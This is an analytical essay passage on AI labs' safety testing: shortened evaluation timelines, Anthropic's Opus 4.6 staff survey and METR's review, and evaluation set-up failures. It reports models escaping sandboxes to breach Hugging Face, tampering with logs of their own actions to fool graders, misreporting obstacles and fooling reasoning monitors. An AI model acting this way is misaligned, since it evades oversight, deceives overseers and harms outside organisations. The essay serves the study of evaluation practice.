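On the unfavourable reading, Anthropic exceeded its limit on the time between tests by three days and responded by extending the limit by about ninety days, though a two-week grace period would have covered the overrun. A longer interval also makes a reliable safety buffer more important, because models can improve more between tests, yet Anthropic had just admitted that it could not confidently measure one.

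Both readings fit the amendment's text. Records of the next few evaluations would help decide between them by showing whether staff used the extra time for elicitation. The interval may now matter less in practice, because Anthropic releases models so often that the tests before each launch happen before either deadline.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The best-known account of a launch date shortening safety evaluations concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said safety staff were pressed to speed through the new tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a party celebrating the model. Testers completed the evaluations in a single week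 despite complaints from employees, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. A member of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken one week and the timing had been "squeezed", but thought a week was enough. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future. OpenAI therefore came close to admitting that it compressed the tests, but it is much less clear that doing so broke the framework. The framework called for expert human evaluators and outside auditors if the risks were high enough, a requirement that does not guarantee a number of days for testing.

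The team anticipated the problem. Weeks before the launch, it held dry runs so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived, and it booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This allowed evaluators to reject the new model without cancelling the event, but it depended on their finding something alarming, which is less likely in a short test. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

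Employees complained about the precedent set by the shortened test, though they expected GPT-4o to pass. Nothing in the Post's account suggests that the model would have failed a longer test. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February, before the launch, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but days, sometimes less than a week, with the reasoning model o3. One current tester called this "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

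The contrast between six months and a few days is less informative than it looks, because GPT-4 was a new generation of model and OpenAI had little earlier work to build on when testing it. A company that has already built its tests can run them faster, and it may reasonably test less if a new model differs only slightly from the last.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises stronger evidence, which concerns what testers left out. OpenAI had earlier committed to specialised tests for misuse, which can involve fine-tuning a model (training it further on a custom dataset) to bring out a dangerous skill. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Outsiders can check part of the claim in the safety report for o3-mini, which gives a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o on one biological task and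 none for newer models. OpenAI also tested checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods. The absence of a standard is a fair defence against the claim that OpenAI broke a rule, but it does not show that the newer models would have done badly after fine-tuning. Whether OpenAI broke its own promises depends on how specific they were, and not all its staff knew. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised,"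 and described safety procedures as siloed.

### How long outside testers get

By 2026, complaints about short testing periods had spread beyond OpenAI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had previously criticised OpenAI for narrow evaluation periods, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that outside testers had only days with Anthropic's model of that name before its release in February. He linked the short access to the pace of releases, which had reached one every month or two at Anthropic. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also thought the outside testers had too little time for meaningful tests, and credited Anthropic with disclosing this. This evidence is stronger than hearsay because both were commenting on Anthropic's own system card.

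Both worried that a few days of access would not be enough to test a model that did cross a threshold, though neither thought the short access had let a dangerous model through this time. Mowshowitz would probably have been comfortable releasing Opus 4.6 after proper testing, and he considered Anthropic's disclosures much better than its rivals'.

Giving outsiders an extra week before release would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outside evaluations often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. This lets outsiders test the version the public will use, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, when a company uses a model internally. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the July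 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the danger arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from the wider access it recommends, but its point about timing does not depend on that interest.

OpenAI has since agreed to let some outside evaluators in for longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, with limited access, and examine models during training, evaluation and internal use. Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A group already inside the company when training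 ends does not have to start from scratch in the last week. The two groups announced these pilots in November 2026, so it is too early to judge them.

### Launches that gave way

Safety test results sometimes stop a launch. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within authorised limits and the other about reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

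The decision hurt OpenAI commercially. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points out that it came a day before DevDay, the company's event for developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson argues that it was not a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Politics may have played a part, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

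OpenAI had other delays too. In August it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company also slowed the release of an earlier Astra model because of its "critical" cyber capabilities, according to TechSpot. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

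These cases are good evidence that labs do not always put the launch date first. They are weaker evidence about how long the tests were, because a model can fail a short test too. They also come from a summer of serious incidents, when a delay was easier to justify than in a quiet year. And cancelled launches are more likely to make the news than tests that were too short to find anything.

OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's summary of results. In it, OpenAI reported that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds close to one of the two problems that had stopped GPT-6.1, although OpenAI may have measured them differently. The new model also showed more signs of recognising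 when it was being tested, which makes the similar results less reassuring.

Outsiders can't tell from this what the standard is or whether it changed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the September decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions.

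### Can automation make up for lost time?

OpenAI mainly defends shorter tests by arguing that testing no longer needs to take so long. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the April 2025 revision, argued that evaluations have to keep pace because companies can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI had built a growing set of automated evaluations for this purpose, and experts would continue to do "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

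This argument is convincing for some of the work. Ten attempts run in parallel take no longer than one, so a company with enough computing power has little excuse for dropping repeated attempts. Staff can also run the same automated tests on every snapshot, which makes it easier to notice a sudden change. In these cases, the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing took place.

Automation helps less with work that people must do in sequence. Suppose a full evaluation takes 20 days of automated tests, then 10 days of experts running trials and studying the results. Ten times the computing power might cut the automated part to 2 days, and the whole evaluation to 12. A company that allows only 5 days must still drop some of the experts' work or do it on an earlier snapshot of the model, however much computing power it buys. AI agents can take over part of that work, and Anthropic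 used Claude to analyse results and repair the test software. But the company then has to trust the model it is testing.

A fast set of tests can also become outdated, as the automated biology tests for Opus 4.6 largely had, and running it faster does not fix that. Fixed tests are weaker still when the model recognises them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats them as one of three methods, alongside monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It acknowledges that each method has shortcomings. A tight schedule favours fixed tests because they are ready to run.

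The deep dives are important because experts who carry them out on current models can find out when the automated tests have started to miss things. If the Financial Times was right that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older models, this check was out of date for the newer models, where it was most needed.

A company could test its claim about automation by having one team run the short automated evaluation and another run the full procedure on the same models, without seeing each other's results. A third team should first train a hidden dangerous skill into some of the models, because two methods that can't detect such skills would still agree that a harmless model is safe. If the short evaluation found the hidden skills as often as the full one did, the company would have good grounds for using it to save time.

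## When staff judgement replaces a fixed test

Once a model scores above the threshold on a rule-out test, staff need a harder test to clear the model. Building one takes time because somebody has to devise the tasks, check that they are solvable and measure how well human experts do on them. If no harder test is ready by the launch date, the company can delay the launch, apply stronger safeguards anyway or ask experts for their judgement.

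Asking experts is quick, but their opinions are easier to sway than a test score. An expert inside the company usually knows when the launch is due and which answer would delay it. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has described pressure to conclude that a model lacks certain capabilities. Staff can also sway a test, for example through weak elicitation, but whoever set the pass mark at least did so before seeing the result.

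### The tests that Opus 4.6 outgrew

Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-documented case. Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had two sets of research tasks for ruling this out.

In one set of tests, models improve machine-learning code. For speeding up low-level code, Anthropic had set the threshold at a hundredfold speed-up. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one, and Anthropic estimated that 300-fold represents about 40 hours of expert work. The model also made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, against a threshold of four. It still failed some tasks, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66 per cent of the complex tests against a threshold of 90. Anthropic nevertheless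 judged the set saturated or close to it, meaning that scores were too high for the tests to rule anything out, and said it would stop using them.

The other set consists of research tasks based partly on scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own projects. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out AI R&D-4, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. The person who designed the tests chose that threshold by judgement, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February as the first of its periodic reports on catastrophic risk. Opus 4.5 had already exceeded it with 0.604, so Anthropic had warning one model earlier that the test was becoming less useful. But a fixed test of open-ended research that takes weeks is hard to build, and Anthropic thought that measuring how models affected its own researchers' work might be more accurate.

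Anthropic had said that a score above 0.6 would call for closer scrutiny, so consulting experts was not clearly a departure from its procedure. However, it had not set a rule in advance for how the experts' answers would decide the matter.

### Sixteen employees

Anthropic asked sixteen members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their field within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

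Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as very low estimates of how much the model sped up their own work. By Anthropic's account, each of the five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as none out of sixteen.

The reasons staff gave are probably better evidence than the count. Staff thought the model could not manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of context in large codebases. Anthropic also looked at how staff used the model and found many real research tasks it had failed that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures show that the model could not yet do all of such a researcher's job, at least with the tools it had.

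METR examined the survey in detail in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). It saw the survey questions and other unpublished material under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR found several features of the survey that could have made the model look less capable.

### How the survey could bias the result

The lowest answer available on the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees would have chosen it whether they saw a 1 per cent or a 40 per cent chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, which are very different situations for a company deciding on safeguards. If all sixteen had put the chance at 40 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR rated this a significant issue, its term for one that creates meaningful uncertainty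 about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion.

Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and introduced it as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". ASL-4 was the next level of safeguards, so respondents knew that a worrying answer could lead to it. The main question also appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which may have encouraged respondents not to expect them either. METR called the framing a minor issue and did not think mentioning the survey's purpose was inappropriate. Some employees might even have answered more cautiously because they knew their answers could affect safeguards.

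METR was also concerned that the follow-up conversations could have influenced the five respondents, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It rated this a minor issue too. Anthropic had given it summaries of the conversations, and METR had no reason to think they had put strong pressure on anyone.

Following up only with employees who gave worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody feels any pressure, because it can only reduce the number of those answers or leave it unchanged. Suppose 100 employees take part, 30 of them really think the model meets the threshold, and 10 per cent of each group answer wrongly because they misread the question. The first count will show 34 people saying yes, of whom 27 mean it. If the company talks only to those 34 and corrects every mistake, the count falls to 27. The three people who said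 no by mistake are never contacted, so the final figure is lower than the true figure of 30.

Anthropic has a partial defence. Mistaking the threshold for an easier one could produce only false alarms, because anyone who said no to the easier threshold would also say no to the harder one. But Anthropic said that some of the five had changed their minds on reflection. Reflection could also have changed a no to a yes, and the other eleven were not similarly invited to reconsider.

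One of the five never directly gave the low answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but it counted the missing answer as a no. It wrote in the Risk Report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR suggested saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, had put the chance below 50 per cent. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in the summary of its original review. The miscount makes the result sound unanimous when it was not, though one answer in sixteen makes little difference to the average opinion.

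The Risk Report also omitted the word "modest" when it described the scaffolding improvements that Anthropic had asked staff about. METR considered this minor, but it may matter more because Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that some respondents thought the model would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools. The experimental scaffold that more than doubled the model's coding result gives their view some support.

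In earlier surveys, Anthropic had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time it deliberately included people in general research and infrastructure roles. That gave a more representative picture of the work, but people who use a model less may not know what it can do with careful prompting. METR was sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work because of its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. It especially doubted that staff could judge the upper limits of a model they had not used much. Some answers also drew on experience with earlier snapshots of Opus 4.6.

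Sixteen people is a small sample, though METR considered this minor as well. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all sixteen had said no, the formula for clean launch records would give an upper bound of about 17 per cent on the share of its technical staff who disagreed. A larger survey would lower that bound but would not help if most of the staff were wrong about the model.

### METR's verdict and Anthropic's case

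METR found no issue that it rated critical, and it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it judged the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate to establish that conclusion, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to that evidence. It relied instead on its own evaluations of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

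Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it released the model. METR's agreement therefore suggests that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic had good enough grounds on launch day. The same method could give the wrong answer for a more capable model.

METR also objected that Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development, without giving an explicit argument for doing so. Its other objection was that Anthropic considered only full automation. Research could still accelerate dramatically if models ran all the experiments and did all the engineering while people chose the direction.

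To its credit, Anthropic had already published most of the awkward facts. In the system card it gave the original split of eleven, three and two, described the follow-up conversations, and called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It wrote that it was in a "gray zone" and thought models would very probably cross the threshold in the near future. Anthropic also gave METR the survey questions and told it about the missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of that answer and restore the word "modest", and prepared a second version of its review on that basis.

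Anthropic had also made the survey's result matter less. A model that crossed AI R&D-4 would have needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Anthropic prepared such a case anyway, in its *Sabotage Risk Report*, so that its compliance would not depend on a subjective judgement of the model's abilities. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting arguments weak.

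If the survey had gone the other way, the main difference would have been timing, since Anthropic published the sabotage report several days after the launch. This is a better defence than the survey itself, because a company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as though it has. Doing so is harder when the stronger safeguards are expensive or would take months to build.

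### How Anthropic makes the judgement now

In late February, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained AI R&D-4. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the new policy, with less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the model's system card.

A model now reaches the threshold for automated research if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress compared with the rate before AI assistance. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that this is an early warning. Anthropic is most concerned about a feedback loop in which AI research speeds itself up, producing the equivalent of at least a thousandfold increase in scale within a year. The new threshold answers one of METR's objections, because research could double in speed long before AI could do all of it.

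In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that AI was accelerating its research, but by less than a factor of two. It was less confident than before because task-based tests no longer captured capability gains, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

This judgement still depends heavily on opinion, because staff cannot observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI and have to estimate it. On the company's index of model capabilities, its Opus models were close to the long-term trend, while the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic believed AI assistance had not caused that jump. If it was wrong, AI had accelerated progress more than it thought. Anthropic also looked at other fields, as METR had in effect asked, but some of that evidence was thin. According to Mowshowitz, its estimate that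 AI had sped up robotics research by 10 per cent came from a single interview.

Anthropic has also built a harder test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. It leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. Mowshowitz gives scores of 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 per cent for Model 2, which is unreleased. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. That figure is a guess, and diagnosing problems is only part of research. But Anthropic stated it before any of these models had reached it, so outsiders will be able to see how the company responds if one does.

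The question Anthropic asked its staff in February has since become harder to answer with a no. Mowshowitz reports that substantial numbers of engineers now say a model could potentially replace junior employees within several months. In February, such answers would have counted towards AI R&D-4. In August, Anthropic used a much higher bar when it concluded that AI could not replace its research staff as a whole, including senior people.

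Mowshowitz expects labs to use their discretion. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he thinks the lab would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it, and he thinks it would also act on a plainly dangerous model that technically fell short. He would still prefer companies to honour thresholds they now think are mistaken, because they are likely to rationalise when rushing to release a model.

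### When expert judgement is good enough

Some abilities are too open-ended to score automatically. Experienced researchers can judge better than any test available in February whether a model can manage a vague project for a week, or recognise that a simple solution is better than a clever one. Their judgement is most useful when they assess work the model has done, have no stake in the answer, and apply a standard chosen beforehand.

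Anthropic came closer to a fixed test in its trial on creative biology. It divided twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology into one group with the model and another with only the internet. Participants had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed plans, which several experts graded independently. Anthropic had recorded in advance that the result would count as worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants succeeded fully. The model roughly doubled scores, but the result did not meet the second condition because experts did not broadly judge any plan likely to succeed. A critic might think that condition too demanding, but can at least see that it decided the outcome.

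A written standard can still change. In a separate trial, experts wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 errors with the model's help as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model must now help participants avoid more errors before it raises concern. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, which is above both thresholds, so the change did not affect the outcome. Readers can check this because Anthropic published both figures.

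The length of that trial also changed. Participants had three days with Opus 4.6 but four with Opus 4.5, whose users averaged 5.6 errors. Anthropic acknowledged that the shorter time could partly explain why Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful.

A decision rule written before the staff survey would have settled how to interpret the first answers. Five of the sixteen employees initially thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, already or within three months. Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as possibly crossed if the rule was that any such answer prevented a rule-out, whereas the model would have passed without follow-up conversations if the rule required a majority. Anthropic wrote that it would broadly expect a model that had crossed the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all fields. Five of sixteen would probably not have met that standard.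 But the standard requires evidence that a model is dangerous before anyone acts, much as NASA's managers did on the night before the Challenger launch.

METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, a clearer account of how long participants had used the model, and either adding an answer option such as "less than 1 per cent" or letting respondents enter any percentage. A company could also commit to following up with everyone or with no one, and decide how many high answers would lead to stronger safeguards. It would be sensible to keep that number from respondents, since employees may hesitate to give a high answer if they know that one more will delay the launch.

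If the question turns out to be confusing, as this one apparently was, following such a rule rigidly would mean acting on answers that people did not intend. The company could instead reword the question, ask everyone again and publish both sets of results. A rule also cannot make people better at predicting what a model will do, though checking their predictions afterwards might. Anthropic asked its staff in February what would be possible within three months, so by May it could have compared their answers with what its engineers had managed to get Opus 4.6 to do.

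## Evaluation software and test environments that do not match their description

A fixed test is harder to sway than a survey of employees, but it runs on software, which can have faults. When a company reports that a model solved 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, the figure depends on several programs that give the model its tools, keep it away from real systems, grade its answers and log what happened. If any of these programs works differently from how staff believe it does, they can follow the written procedure exactly and still run a different test from the one it describes.

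According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), researchers who evaluated thousands of benchmarks thought 5 per cent could have serious flaws. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software through which the model works on a task, even when that software has no faults. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on a set of command-line tasks, the model scored 57.5 per cent with one scaffold and 64.7 per cent with OpenAI's own. A procedure that names only the benchmark would allow either scaffold.

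### A model that repairs its own test

Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations "under time pressure", according to the system card. This compromises the test's independence, because a model with hidden goals could change the software that measures it, for example to make itself look less capable.

The model could also spoil the test by mistake. Suppose a grader crashes on some unusual but correct answers, and a hurried engineer asks the model to stop the crashes. The model changes the grader to count those answers as failures. The crashes stop and the change looks routine, but the model now scores lower on a dangerous task than it should. A human programmer could make the same mistake, but if the model also analyses the results, it may overlook its own error.

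Anthropic thought the risk was small partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. This reasoning is partly circular if it relied on tests that the model had helped to repair, though outside groups also tested the model's behaviour. The company also believed that models trained by its standard methods were unlikely to have such goals. Neither reason addresses honest mistakes, but Anthropic's warning about code changes that staff don't fully understand does, and the company said it was developing mitigations.

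Here Anthropic itself connects the practice with haste, though it does not say that any result was wrong. On 17 February, after the launch, it lowered the model's score on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent because an improved detector had found three more cases of cheating. Nothing suggests that the model's repairs caused the original error.

### A simulation connected to the internet

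Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online.

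An outside company, Irregular, built all four tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and states that neither knew the connection was open. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional, but adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. The two companies therefore had to agree for each test whether the connection should be open. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each set-up with its customers, which suggests that the earlier process was inadequate. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every internet path beforehand would have helped, but neither company has made clear whose job that was.

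The misunderstanding resembles the one in Snook's account of the Black Hawk shootdown, where each unit relied on a false belief about what another was doing. But it is unclear whether this is drift, because nobody has shown that these environments were once properly sealed and gradually became less so.

The error lasted for months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and by the next day had found three cases, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When executives approved that model's release in February, they therefore did not know that one of its tests had reached real systems.

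Anthropic missed the January case at first because the AI agent it used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap while gathering records for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

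Independence is again a problem when Claude reviews Claude's records. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Network records are better evidence of whether a test is sealed, because they don't depend on what the model writes.

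The harmful runs were also rare. The three incidents disclosed in July involved six of 141,006 runs, so someone who read a random 1 per cent of all runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing one of the six. But staff could have discovered the fault without finding a harmful run, by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before starting.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In April it had begun a company-wide effort to improve security and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. For most high-risk evaluations, Anthropic only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

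The false prompt also made the models' behaviour harder to interpret. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had written that it believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong. It concluded that the models had acted recklessly and dismissed considerable evidence that the internet was real, so the set-up error that gave them the opportunity does not fully explain their behaviour.

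Irregular's second failed check involved a test whose fictional target shared its name with a real website. The company usually checks invented names against existing companies and sites but missed this one. It now wants to repeat the check before each run because new websites keep appearing. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that repeating the check helps only if the name became a problem after Irregular wrote the test. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* also quotes his complaint that the company did not give dates for the fixes, say who was responsible for them, or provide criteria that outsiders could check.

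The accounts also differ on how many evaluation scenarios had the fault. Irregular traced it to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic had described a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing one scenario would not have fixed the problem.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta had incidents with the same contractor, Irregular. OpenAI also described tests that should have been isolated but were not. Meta said Irregular had incorrectly allowed internet access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Three competing labs were therefore exposed to one supplier's mistake, although outside testers are supposed to provide an independent check.

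None of these companies links the error to a launch schedule. Irregular comes closest, saying that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which involves at least thousands of simulations. That leaves little time to inspect a set-up, but Irregular does not say this caused the error. On this evidence, the incidents came from a set-up error and not from launch pressure.

### OpenAI's sandbox

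In the July incident, models that OpenAI was testing reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) initially described the test environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages through an internal service. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company had "tested and validated" this sandbox before the incident. But the package service contained unknown flaws, which the models used to reach the internet. The description became false while the tests were running, so a check at the start would not have been enough.

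OpenAI had earlier warnings in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the message board was. They had the package service rebuilt, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had internet access again.

OpenAI still did not realise what was happening when Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the break-in, about eight weeks after the first warning.

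OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but had not applied it to these evaluations. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, responded much faster to an incident in its own testing, where it began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. However, it had deliberately given the model internet access, so its staff had more reason to watch the connection than people who believed a model had no access.

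The grader also did not match its public description. The models were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of difficult hacking tasks. In the published version, a model passes only if it finds a hidden answer by exploiting the intended weakness. OpenAI's internal version did not check whether the model had exploited that weakness. Many agents had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, so the grader could have credited them with skills they had not shown. Unlike most shortcuts in testing, this one would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

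The logs were also unreliable. METR and the research group Redwood Research, which investigated the incident, told Fortune that the agents had run a large project to tamper with records of their own actions. According to Forlini, the agents wanted to convince the grader that their answers were legitimate. An evaluator who relied only on those records could have mistaken cheating for success.

No source attributes this failure to a launch date, and OpenAI gave some evidence against that explanation. The model that led the activity was a research prototype never intended for release, and no model planned for an upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. Nobody has explained why OpenAI resumed the tests so soon after the July security incident. Without evidence linking it to launch pressure, this failure too is a set-up error.

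### Accidental training on written reasoning

Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is cheating, but training can make this evidence less reliable. If a company penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model may learn to take them without mentioning them. Someone who read only the reasoning would then think the model was becoming more honest.

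Anthropic tries not to train on its models' reasoning, because doing so could teach them to hide it. But it found that several misconfigurations had caused it to train on reasoning by accident in a fraction of its runs. It also found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. By spring 2026, staff were producing training environments faster than the company could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

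Anthropic's case looks more like drift than the test incidents do, because the faults accumulated as the workload grew. But the pressure came from the volume of work, and Anthropic does not mention a launch date, so the accidental training also counts as a set-up error.

### Checking the set-up

Anthropic now asks every outside organisation to verify the configuration before each evaluation of an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test machines should have no internet access apart from a connection to the model. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that cannot finish a task tend to look for ways around its limits. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of a set of 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

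Anthropic also wants testers to word limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." If someone has left a connection open, that rule still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" is false. During the run, a monitor configured with these limits should alert a person and stop the test if the model exceeds them.

To find flaws that inspecting the settings would miss, testers should have the model try to escape the sandbox under close human supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. The model could find a way out and not report it, which would give the testers false confidence, so they also need a separate record of its network traffic.

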